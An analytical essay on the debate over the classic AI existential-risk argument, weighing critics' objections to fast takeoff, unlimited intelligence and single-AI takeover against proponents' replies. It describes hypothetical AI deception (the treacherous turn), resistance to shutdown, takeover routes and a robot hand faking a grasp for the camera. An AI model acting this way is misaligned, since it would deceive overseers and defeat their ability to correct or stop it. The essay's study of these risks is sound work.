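# Did early critics attack premises that the AI risk argument does not need?

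## What did the classic argument say, and what did its early critics attack?

The AI risk case is the argument that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all pointed to such dangers in the twentieth century, but the detailed version is more recent and comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, developed it in essays, and Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, gave it its fullest statement in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Later writers call this the classic argument. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) introduced *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, a podcast interview with an Oxford researcher, by remarking that few people besides Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written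 about existential accidents with AI, and that few sceptics had examined the argument point by point.

From 2014 on, several well-known technologists and scientists objected that the argument for AI risk makes too many assumptions. In this objection, the stacked-assumptions charge, they argued that many uncertain premises must all be true for the argument to work, so its conclusion is improbable even if no single premise is absurd. For example, seven independent premises that are each 80% likely have about a 21% chance of all being true. Proponents answered that the critics had attacked premises the argument doesn't need, namely a very fast takeoff, unlimited intelligence, and one AI seizing control.

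### The steps of the classic argument

1. People will at some point build AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work. Brains are physical things that think, so thinking machines are possible in principle. Bostrom gave no date.

2. That AI will pass quickly to *superintelligence*, which Bostrom defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". AI research is itself cognitive work, so an AI as good as its makers can help design a better one, which can design a better one still. This accelerating loop is the *intelligence explosion*, also known as recursive self-improvement or "FOOM". On the definition that the philosopher David Thorstad gives, it ends with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who made them. A *fast takeoff* is the version in which the whole passage takes minutes to days, too little time for people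 to respond. (A *discontinuity* is something else: a jump above the previous trend. Progress can be very fast without one, if the trend was already steep.)

3. The first superintelligence gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to take control of the world against all opposition. Speed matters here, because a system that goes from human level to far beyond it in a week has no close rival when it arrives.

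4. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The stock example is a machine that wants only paperclips. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) has a plain illustration: an agent compares two plans, writing poetry and building a paperclip factory, purely by the number of paperclips it expects from each. It will pick the factory, however good a case someone makes for the poetry.

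5. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that most final goals give reasons to seek resources, self-preservation and control. Nobody has to program in a fear of death. For almost any goal, the agent gets more of what it is after in the worlds where it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

6. A weak AI with such goals has a reason to behave well, since its makers would otherwise correct it or shut it down. Once it is strong enough, that reason lapses. This is the *treacherous turn*, and it implies that good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of good goals.

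7. So catastrophe is the default outcome. The first superintelligence gets to shape the future, its final goals probably leave out most of what people care about, and whatever they are it has reasons to take the resources people live on.

"Default" here means what happens if nobody solves the control problem beforehand. Bostrom did not think doom was certain, and he had high hopes for a world in which someone solves that problem.

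The argument makes claims about the machine's power (how capable it becomes, how quickly, and what it can do with that capability) and about its goals. The critics mostly attacked the claims about power.

### The premises as the critics listed them

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave the most careful reconstruction of the argument in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016. The text is on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He listed six premises that Bostrom needs: (1) thinking minds exist; (2) the brain is ordinary matter, so electronics could in principle copy what it does; (3) the space of possible minds is large, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level; (4) computers can still get several orders of magnitude smaller and faster; (5) an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, even when redesigning itself;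 and (6) it would want to improve itself, whatever its goals. Cegłowski readily grants the first two, but he finds the whole argument "somewhat silly, and full of unwarranted assumptions", and he distrusts people who feel confident at the end of "a long chain of abstract reasoning". Boing Boing summarised the talk again this June in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026).

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, wrote in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017) that people who fear an AI takeover make five assumptions: that AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate, that we will make it general-purpose like our own minds, that we can make human intelligence in silicon, that "intelligence can be expanded without limit", and that an exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems. He found no evidence for any of them.

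The two lists overlap less than one would expect, given that both men had the same scenario in view. They differ, for example, on the premise about a ceiling on intelligence. Cegłowski's version is only that the ceiling is not just above human level. He says there is "likely to be some natural limit", which might be twice human intelligence or sixty thousand times it. Kelly's version is that there is no ceiling at all, a much stronger claim that is easier to attack. He argues against it by noting that temperature, space and speed are all finite. He also asks "Why can't we be at the maximum?" Either version would be undermined if we were, but he offers no evidence that we are.

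Kelly's fifth assumption concerns what optimists about the Singularity hope for, such as curing cancer and ending ageing, and a catastrophe requires neither. But his reasoning against it does bear on the classic argument. He uses "thinkism" for the idea that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress. He objects that cells metabolise at their own pace and particle physics needs colliders, so even a brilliant machine would have to wait for its experiments.

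François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, attacked only one premise in "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017). Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). As quoted there, Chollet takes the "basic premise" to be that a first "seed AI", slightly better than humans at general problem-solving, would start designing better AIs and "immediately leave human intelligence in the dust". He objects that intelligence is always specialised to some problem, citing the "no free lunch" theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He also argues that people with extreme IQs do not take over the world, and that new technology comes from whole civilisations working over generations. Finally, he argues that systems that feed on their own output run into bottlenecks,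 so in practice they show "linear or sigmoidal improvement" (sigmoidal growth speeds up and then levels off).

Chollet was criticizing a view that Yudkowsky, by his own account, had held. Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" in 1998, accepted Chollet's description as "more or less what I meant" by it at the time. He added that he would now talk more generally about "capability gain", with recursive self-improvement as one input among several. This is a shift of emphasis that could be called a first step away from the premise.

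Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected on timing. His September 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review* relied on a poll of fellows of the AAAI, the main American AI society. The poll's single question quoted Bostrom's definition and asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of 193 fellows answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated anything past 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts see a threat. He had earlier made a quite different objection, that the dystopian picture "equates intelligence with autonomy" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, 2015).

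In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker attributed two fallacies and two further premises to the argument, in a chapter he adapted for Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*. The first fallacy is to confuse intelligence with motivation, by assuming that anything intelligent must want to dominate. The second is to think of intelligence as "a boundless continuum of potency". He argued that it is "a contraption of gadgets", each good for its own kind of problem. He also called the scenarios in which a machine pursues a badly chosen goal to a terrible end "self-refuting", because they depend on two premises. One is that humans are gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The other is that the AI is brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what anyone meant.

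### Where the objections land

The three premises in bold are the ones on which the dispute turns.

| Premise | Cegłowski | Kelly | Chollet | Etzioni | Pinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is near | — | Attacks: no sign of exponential progress | — | Attacks: most experts chose more than 25 years | Attacks: general AI is not around the corner |
| Intelligence is one general quantity | Attacks: the concept is slippery | Attacks: it has many dimensions | Attacks: it depends on a specific problem | — | Attacks: it is a set of gadgets |
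| **Fast takeoff** | Attacks: no part of an AI to optimise over and over | Attacks: experiments take calendar time | Attacks: bottlenecks | — | Attacks: "no signs of foom" |
| **Unlimited intelligence** | Does not ascribe it to Bostrom | Attacks: everything physical is finite | In part: the environment sets a hard limit | — | Attacks: no boundless continuum |
| **A single AI taking over** | Attacks: cleverness does not ensure control | In part: no one machine will outdo us at everything | In part: AIs will feed into a wider civilisation | — | Attacks: powerless without human cooperation |
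| Orthogonality | Attacks: complex minds have complex motives | — | — | — | Accepts it, then seems to deny it |
| Instrumental convergence | Attacks: a brilliant AI might be idle | — | — | Attacks: intelligence is not autonomy | Attacks: the urge to dominate comes from evolution |
| Makers give the AI a bad goal and miss it in testing | — | — | — | — | Attacks: "self-refuting" |

Every critic except Etzioni attacked fast takeoff, mostly because work in the physical world is slow. Pinker borrows the best example from the computer scientist Ramez Naam. Even if a superintelligent AI could design a faster chip in an instant, somebody would still have to build the fabrication plant, ship in materials from around the world and find the electricity. Cegłowski objects for a different reason. Nobody can find the part of a brain that is good at brain surgery, operate on it to improve it and repeat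 the process, and he suspects that artificial minds will be as interconnected as brains. He also expects a new AI to need a long period of learning among people, at human speed.

Bostrom claimed that a single AI could take over, but the critics mostly argued about a related question, whether superior intelligence can overcome physical strength or a refusal to cooperate. They pointed out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, and that the Australian army lost to the emus in the 1930s. Pinker described AI as "an impotent brain in a vat" unless humans help it. MIRI replied that an AI with an internet connection can hire people. A decisive strategic advantage also requires one system to pull ahead of all the other AIs, and the critics said less about that. Kelly and Chollet come closest to addressing it, since both expect many machines to be integrated into human society,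 with none of them in charge.

Critics treated the claim about an AI's goals less thoroughly, and some of their objections fail. Cegłowski rejects orthogonality outright. He argues that complex minds probably have complex motivations, so the paperclip machine would more likely write poems about paperclips. That is a real disagreement, though as MIRI pointed out, a mind with complicated motives need not have kind ones. He also asks how we are to build a safe superintelligence if we "can't even build a secure webcam". This argument works against him, because it casts doubt on the proposed remedy without making the danger any smaller.

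Pinker is harder to classify. He writes, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", which is very nearly the orthogonality thesis, though he offers it as a refutation of the people who hold that thesis. He means to refute the idea that intelligent machines would lust after power as some primates do. Instrumental convergence does not require lust, only that a machine would get less of its task done if someone switched it off. Later he argues that the ability to balance conflicting goals and read a speaker's intentions "is intelligence", so a smart enough machine could not make the crude mistakes in the stories. Perhaps he is right, but a machine can know what people meant without having that as its goal, and his own distinction between being smart and wanting something allows for this. His point that engineers test things is better, but the adapted chapter does not discuss the treacherous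 turn, the step in the classic argument that explains why testing might fail.

Ben Garfinkel, the researcher whom Lempel and colleagues interviewed in 2020, supports work on AI safety but raised a more probing objection to instrumental convergence. He argues that one cannot predict a technology by counting its possible designs. Most possible ways to build an aeroplane leave at least one window open, yet aeroplanes fly with their windows shut because people design them for a purpose. So even if most possible goals are dangerous, the risk depends on which goals the process of building AI tends to produce. None of the five earlier critics put the objection this way.

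### The proponents' reply

The simplest reply to critics was to deny having assumed the premise they attacked. An early example is the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). It rejects the view that AI progresses exponentially in general, predicts human-level AI later than AI scientists tend to, and says nobody is worried that a machine will "wake up" and want to kill us. It argues for starting research early on the grounds that the research would take decades.

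The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave Etzioni the same answer in the magazine that had run his article. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they pointed out that his poll had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had responded to the poll himself, and his answer of "more than 25 years" placed him among the experts who supposedly saw no threat. They also noted that Bostrom had written that an imminent breakthrough was "no part of the argument in this book", and that he thought the experts he had surveyed put too little probability on late dates. They compared dismissing the risk because superintelligence may be decades away to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

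They also cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is better evidence about danger than Etzioni's survey, but it groups bad outcomes with catastrophic ones, so it doesn't show how many respondents feared extinction.

Dafoe and Russell were clearly right about timing. Bostrom had disclaimed in print the premise that superintelligence is near, and removing it leaves the rest of the argument unchanged. One can doubt that superintelligence is near and still expect it. For example, Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* said that the Singularity was not imminent but found Kelly's case against superhuman AI unconvincing. Etzioni's published response apologised for quoting an insult to Bostrom and agreed that the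 media had misrepresented his work, but it did not defend the inference from "more than 25 years" to "no threat".

Dafoe and Russell went on to say that the risk comes from the unpredictability and possible irreversibility of "deploying an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", and does not require a malevolent consciousness. They traced this problem to Wiener in 1960, and Russell later made it the centre of his own argument. Their account does not assume a fast takeoff, unlimited intelligence or a single AI that takes over. If it is enough to establish the AI risk case, then most of the entries in the bold rows of the table are irrelevant, and the critics were attacking "straw men", as *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* says of Pinker.

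Proponents had a disclaimer about timing but none like it about fast takeoff, and in 2017 they were still defending self-improvement on its merits. When Cegłowski said that minds cannot operate on themselves, MIRI answered that an AI which finds a better way to compute can "push a patch to itself, restart, and then start working better". MIRI did not say that the argument could do without self-improvement, so a critic who read the reply could reasonably conclude that the premise mattered.

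For the reply to succeed on the three disputed premises, proponents have to remove each one and show that the remaining argument still leads to extinction or permanent loss of control, with roughly the original probability. Showing that advanced AI could do a lot of harm is not enough, since Cegłowski and Kelly would both accept that. Any premise added as a replacement needs its own support. Bostrom argued that a mistake with AI could not be undone because the machine would get too strong too quickly, leaving nobody able to oppose it. Dafoe and Russell also refer to "irreversibility", but without that explanation.

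## What does it mean for an argument to need a premise?

A proponent who says that the AI risk case does not need a fast takeoff could mean any of three things.

Saying that an argument does not need a premise may mean that the conclusion still follows from the other premises. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), the machine learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna thought an intelligence explosion relatively likely, but wrote that she would expect an existential risk from general AI even if she knew that an explosion was impossible. She relied instead on incentives to keep making AI more powerful, instrumental convergence, unintended consequences, the difficulty of putting human values into code, the possibility that an AI could understand those values without adopting them, and the difficulty of containing software that can copy itself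 across the internet. One can argue for catastrophe from these premises without assuming an explosion.

Or the claim may be that catastrophe stays about as likely without the premise. This is stronger than the claim about derivation and doesn't follow from it, because the remaining premises may support the conclusion only weakly. The logicians Adams and Levine pointed out in 1975 that people who draw an inference usually want some assurance that the conclusion is probable, as well as that it follows from premises they accept.

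Finally, the premise may have been only an illustration. Nobody's argument depends on the paperclip maximiser, so proving that no company would ever build one refutes only an example. Fast takeoff is harder to describe as an illustration, because Bostrom used it to explain why one AI would have no rivals and why nobody could undo a mistake.

Much of the dispute arises because proponents establish the claim about derivation while critics deny the claim about probability. In *Why are we worried about ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), a forum user called Sinclair complains of a "bait and switch". Sinclair says that when people are asked what the danger is without an intelligence explosion, they list small problems "not too different from other tech". Another user asked whether Sinclair meant that every argument for existential risk needs the explosion, since with more time "we'll figure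 it out as we go". Sinclair answered that this was closer to the complaint.

Sinclair could accept every item on Krakovna's list and still say this. They disagree about how well people would cope with more time. Krakovna thought governments and universities might be too slow even for an AI that took months or years to reach or pass human level. She may be right, but that is a further claim about institutions that needs its own evidence.

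### A worked example

Let F be a fast takeoff and C a catastrophe, and write P(C|F) for the probability of C given F. The law of total probability splits the chance of catastrophe into the part that comes through a fast takeoff and the part that doesn't:

P(C) = P(F) × P(C|F) + P(not F) × P(C|not F)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the probability of a fast takeoff, P(F), at 0.2, P(C|F) at 0.5 and P(C|not F) at 0.05. The risk, P(C), is then 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14. If a critic proves that takeoff will not be fast, P(F) drops to zero and P(C) to 0.05. A claim that the risk is above 1% survives, so it did not need F, but a claim that the risk is above 10% is refuted.

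If P(C|not F) is instead 0.45 and the other numbers stay the same, the total risk is 0.10 + 0.36 = 0.46. A perfect refutation of F lowers it only to 0.45, so a critic who wins the argument about takeoff has barely reduced the risk.

In general, refuting F lowers the probability of catastrophe by P(F) × [P(C|F) − P(C|not F)], which is 0.09 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. A premise is load-bearing if refuting it would substantially lower the probability of the conclusion. An improbable premise can be load-bearing. In the first case, F has only a 20% chance of being true, yet scenarios in which it is true account for 0.10 of the 0.14 probability of catastrophe. The early critics' objections to fast takeoff bear on P(F), but whether those objections matter also depends on P(C|not F).

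Real cases are messier for two reasons. First, critics rarely refute a premise outright, and they may not have to. Halving P(F) in the first case lowers the total to 0.095, which is already below 10%. Second, a reason for doubting F may also be a reason for doubting the rest of the argument. If slow experiments and factories rule out a fast takeoff, as Kelly and Naam thought, they will also limit an AI that arrives slowly, so a proponent who grants the point about takeoff may also have to lower P(C|not F) from 0.05.

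In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to measure how much particular questions matter to people who disagree about the risk. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people worried about AI, all domain experts, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record). After eight weeks, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates most. The answer to one of the best questions they found should narrow the gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point.

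Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outdo humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (the medians were 88% for the worried group and 90% for the sceptics). The AI risk case needs this premise, but it explained almost none of the disagreement. The questions that would change one group's minds were also mostly different from those that would change the other's. The worried participants' top questions tended to concern alignment (getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend), while the sceptics' tended to concern lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The sample is small, and the organisers picked people because they disagreed, but the results do show that one person's conclusion can depend on a premise that another's doesn't, because of what else they believe.

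### Four strengths of conclusion

Whether an argument needs a premise depends on how strong its conclusion is. There are four strengths to keep apart:

- *Possible.* The chance of catastrophe is too large to dismiss, say above 1%.
- *Worth serious precaution.* The chance is large enough, given what is at stake, to justify real costs now. No single number marks the line. The one-sentence statement of 2023, which Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* quotes, calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" and gives no probability.
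- *Likely.* Catastrophe is more probable than not.
- *Nearly certain.* The chance is above 90%, say.

In the first case above, refuting F doesn't undermine "possible", and perhaps not "worth serious precaution" either, since most people would consider a 5% chance of extinction reason enough to take precautions. Neither case reaches "likely", with or without F. If P(F) is 0.2 and every fast takeoff ends in catastrophe, P(C|not F) must still be 0.875 for P(C) to reach 0.9, or "nearly certain". So someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe but doubts that takeoff will be fast must think a slower takeoff is almost as likely to end in catastrophe.

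Tom Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, applied this kind of test to Bostrom's book. He concluded that the book's case for existential catastrophe being likely rests on the assumption of a discontinuity. A reader of the essay replied that many people moved by the arguments from discontinuity think a discontinuity is less than 50% likely, and prepare for one anyway. The two points are compatible, because these people are defending the conclusion that the risk is "worth serious precaution". They may still need the premise, since some might work on something else if they came to think a discontinuity was even less likely.

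An argument can need fewer premises if its conclusion is weaker. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* makes no assumption about how fast takeoff will be or how many AIs there will be, and it doesn't assume that AI will have goals. It starts from the power that people gain by developing AI and from the history of quick increases in human power, and offers "a case for concern". That argument may be sound, but it would need more premises to show that catastrophe is likely.

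The content of the conclusion can change too. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the median estimates were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, so most of the disagreement disappeared. Adamczewski also noticed that two proponents, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, had dropped the premise of a discontinuity and kept the premise of misaligned goals, but seemed undecided about whether the outcome would count as an existential catastrophe. It is fine to argue for a different conclusion, provided that the arguer says so and doesn't return to the old one once critics stop objecting (a manoeuvre known as motte and bailey).

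### Paying for a dropped premise

An arguer who drops a premise but wants to keep the conclusion as strong as before usually has to add a premise or strengthen one that remains. If AI improves over twenty years instead of two days, people will probably see weak systems misbehave and try to correct them, so the arguer has to explain why they would fail. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay imagined decades of worsening accidents, either because alignment is so hard that nobody gets it right or because safe systems are so much weaker that people keep tinkering with the unsafe ones. Some countries ban the research and others speed it up, until one accident is an existential catastrophe.

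The story is coherent without a fast takeoff, but it needs another assumption. Either "alignment is hard" must be strengthened to "alignment stays unsolved through decades of public failures", or the argument needs a new premise that people can't resist a dangerous technology. Either may be true, but a critic is entitled to ask for evidence.

Replacing one premise with two can still improve an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) describes a theorem that in a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises, where a statement's uncertainty is one minus its probability. Replacing a premise that is 20% likely with two that are each 90% likely cuts the sum from 0.8 to 0.2, while replacing it with two that are each 50% likely raises the sum to 1. So one can't judge the shorter versions of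 the AI risk case by counting their premises.

The theorem limits how uncertain the conclusion can be, and so sets a minimum for its probability. The actual probability may be higher, because catastrophe could come about in some other way even if one of the premises is false. How much higher depends on what the other ways are. Critics who make the stacked-assumptions charge often treat the minimum as the actual probability.

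### Conjunctive and disjunctive arguments

In a *conjunctive* argument every step must hold, so the conclusion is at most as probable as the least probable step. A *disjunctive* argument needs only one of several routes to hold, so its conclusion is at least as probable as the most probable route. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Joseph Carlsmith's six conditions for catastrophe as an example of a conjunctive model and the model of Nate Soares of MIRI as an example of a disjunctive one. Soares thinks that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, which means that any one of several failures would be enough to destroy it.

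Kaj Sotala's book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) is the fullest disjunctive treatment from the period of the early criticism. In a blog post about it, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Sotala conceded that critics were right to complain of "very specific scenarios that have lots of burdensome details". His remedy was to set out the alternatives at each stage. An AI might become dangerous through an intelligence explosion, through a gradual shift of power to machines, or through a few "crucial capabilities" such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. It might escape, its owners might release it for profit, or it might stay officially confined while nobody dares to overrule its advice. There might be one AI or many.

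A single scenario in Sotala's scheme is still conjunctive, since it takes one item from each list. In the "gradual takeover", for instance, companies and governments hand more and more functions to many AIs because it benefits them, until they depend on the AIs. The disjunction is within each list, so the whole argument has the form "p, and either q or r". Let p be that AIs have goals that conflict with ours, q that one of them gains control through an explosion, and r that many of them gain it gradually. The logician Ernest Adams gave each premise in such an argument a degree of essentialness. Here p gets 1, because the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Premises q and r get 1/2 each, because the argument can lose either one but not both. An irrelevant premise, such as that the AI is conscious, gets 0. A fast takeoff is like q, so it is misleading to call it either "needed" or "not needed".

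Katja Grace structures the argument similarly in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, where she sets out the case before criticising it. Her third step is that ill-motivated superhuman AI systems could take control of the future, and she supports it with a list of options, requiring only "at least one of the following being true". Rapid destruction is one of the options, and an intelligence explosion is only one way it might happen.

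A disjunction helps only if someone has argued for each route. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a total of about 27%, but three with a 0.1% chance each give about 0.3%, so a list of routes alone doesn't show how likely the outcome is. Each route also has its own steps, so a critic can object that each one stacks assumptions. The philosopher Stephen Law (2017) makes a related point about a murder trial in *A cumulative case for existence of God*. If one piece of evidence against the accused turns out to be worthless, the rest may still be enough to convict, but he thinks that what theists call a cumulative case often isn't one. For AI, Kasirzadeh (2024) gives an example of the argument a route needs in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She argues at length for an "accumulative" route, in which smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds,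 and contrasts it with the usual story of a decisive takeover.

The routes may also share a premise. If they all require AIs with conflicting goals, and the chance of that is 30%, then the total probability can't exceed 30%, however many routes there are. The routes may overlap too. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, noted that his four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage were not mutually exclusive, so one can't add up their probabilities.

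The routes must also reach the same conclusion. Sotala's chapter covers AIs that gain only a "major strategic advantage", enough to cause a catastrophe, which he defines as ten million or more deaths. That would be horrifying, but it is not extinction or a permanent loss of control. He suggests that such a disaster could weaken institutions and so make a later, worse failure more likely. This is plausible, but it adds a step to the argument, so routes that rely on it support the AI risk case less than they support the claim that AI could kill a great many people.

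Even a well-supported total probability would not be enough to decide what to do. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that some dangers call for restricting access to advanced AI, while others, such as the concentration of power, call for spreading it more widely. A precaution against one danger can make another more likely, so a policymaker needs to know how probable each one is.

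## Does the case need a fast takeoff?

The claim that takeoff will be fast is easily confused with the claim that it will involve a discontinuity, or jump. The early critics mostly attacked the claim about speed, but most of the conclusions Bostrom's book draws from fast takeoff depend on the jump.

### Speed and jumps

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He expressed the rate of improvement as the effort going into making the system smarter ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of making it smarter ("recalcitrance"). Takeoff is fast if the effort rises sharply, for instance because the AI has started helping to improve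 itself, and the difficulty doesn't rise to match.

Critics who ridiculed a fast takeoff did not refute a moderate one. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it "simply absurd" to think that AI research could go from clearly sub-human to obviously superhuman results in hours or days, since scientific and engineering projects don't work on such timescales. That is a reasonable objection to a takeoff that fast, but according to Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), Bostrom argued that a fast *or moderate* takeoff was highly likely. In the model of Bostrom's that Thorstad describes, the machine's intelligence takes 7.5 months to double for the first time, but reaches a thousand times its starting level before the end of the eighteenth month and then heads for infinity. A year and a half is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's own definition, and it would still leave governments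 very little time.

Technology can improve quickly without a discontinuity. Guns improved through many small inventions, from the arquebus to the musket to the rifle, and the pace rose enormously during the Industrial Revolution, but there was never a great leap. Nuclear weapons did arrive with a leap, because a chain reaction doesn't happen at all until several breakthroughs are in place together. Powered flight also came suddenly, partly because so few people were working on it that one small team could make several of the breakthroughs in a row. Hardly anyone expects too few people to work on AI, so someone who predicts a jump has to argue that AI resembles nuclear weapons, in that self-improvement fizzles out until it passes a threshold and then runs away.

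Without such a threshold, progress can still be alarmingly quick. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the progress in a model by the researcher Tom Davidson to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away, but which nobody would want to ski down. Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them, and would be significantly superhuman within another year. People had been calling this kind of progress a slow takeoff.

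### What the jump did in *Superintelligence*

Adamczewski wrote his analysis at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and published it in May 2019. He found that three steps of Bostrom's argument relied on a discontinuity.

The first is the decisive strategic advantage. To take over the world, the leading AI has to be far ahead of both people and the second-best AI. If capability rises gradually and many groups are developing AI, the second-best AI is only slightly weaker than the leader and can join forces with others against it.

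The jump also ruled out learning by trial and error. If harmless systems are followed almost overnight by one that nobody can stop, people can't recover from their first serious mistake. With a series of systems in between, some will go wrong in ways that people survive and learn from.

Finally, it supported the treacherous turn. An AI that plans to behave well only until it is strong has to become good enough at deception to fool its makers before they catch a less skilled AI trying the same thing. In a summary posted under Adamczewski's essay, a reader points out that without a discontinuity, we would presumably see less capable systems try to hide their goals and fail.

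All three steps help explain why a mistake would be permanent. If the steps fail, Bostrom's premises about goals still imply that AI could behave badly, but they don't explain why people couldn't notice and correct the behavior.

Dropping the premise from one argument doesn't remove it from all the others. Another reader of the essay noticed that worries about an AI arms race, which belong to the newer set of arguments, assume that people *expect* sudden gains to reward whoever moves first, but not that those gains will actually occur.

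### A brain in a box

Ben Garfinkel expressed some doubts about the popular arguments in a 2018 talk, "How sure are we about this AI stuff?" In his 2020 interview with Lempel and colleagues, he objected that the classic presentations assume a particular history of AI, which he called the "brain in a box" scenario, Yudkowsky's phrase. In this scenario, AI consists for some years only of narrow systems that don't change the world much, such as self-driving cars and programs that diagnose diseases from images. Then, over something like a day or a month, someone develops a single system that is about as good as a person at nearly everything.

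This first jump, to a machine with human abilities, comes before the intelligence explosion. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued at length that such a machine would quickly become superintelligent. Garfinkel complained that they tended to treat the first jump as a background assumption.

Garfinkel thought other scenarios were at least as plausible. In one, AI systems learn to do a few more of the tasks that people do each year, and individual systems gradually become more general. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it already does most things much better, and many other very capable systems exist. In another scenario, which he took from his colleague Eric Drexler, general systems never matter much because specialised ones are cheaper and better, as specialised workers are on an assembly line. Garfinkel's best guess was something gradual but too messy to describe.

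If progress is smooth, he said, people are less likely to be caught off guard. Everyone knows that computers won't be 10,000 times faster tomorrow, whereas nobody can predict when a mathematician will find a proof. Institutions can prepare, though he admitted that they may do it badly, as they have with climate change. People will also see small failures before large ones, and can try out safety techniques on crude systems and adjust them as the systems improve. Some of the AI built along the way can help check the rest.

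Garfinkel's interviewer objected that a really clever AI would realise it shouldn't give any warning. He answered that less clever ones would already have tried to deceive people. He recalled a simulated robot hand that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it looked as if it was grasping the object. If training methods tend to produce deception, people who use thousands of AI systems should see a lot of incompetent deception first. *Continuity Assumptions* adds a practical version, in which developers test each new model on tasks designed to elicit deception.

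This seems right up to a point. Garfinkel infers that people will probably notice problems, then infers from this that they will probably fix them. The second inference is much weaker. He said he would be surprised if safety techniques didn't carry over at all from one generation of systems to the next. Someone who thinks very capable systems have different kinds of problems, not just bigger ones, won't be surprised. That person can accept that we will get every early warning Garfinkel expects, and still expect the warnings to be about the wrong problems.

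Garfinkel also said he would take a sudden jump more seriously if someone could show that AI development resembles the part of evolution that separates humans from chimpanzees closely enough. Few generations and few mutations separate the two species, yet chimpanzees can make only very rudimentary tools, while humans can go to the moon.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

Some proponents were themselves giving up the premise of a sudden jump in AI capability. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slow takeoff is more likely because it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than to do the thing itself. He concluded that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a very powerful one that already transforms the economy and the balance of military power.

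He also proposed a test of who is right. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts also gives his companion test, which looks for an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve fast growth. At 3% growth a year, world output takes about 23 years to double. To double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19% a year.

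In a short post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano located the disagreement mainly in what happens before powerful AI exists. He agreed that progress would be extremely fast afterwards, so he should not be read as saying that people will have plenty of time. But he thought that the world would already have changed a great deal by the time powerful AI arrived, and that people would already have seen something like it.

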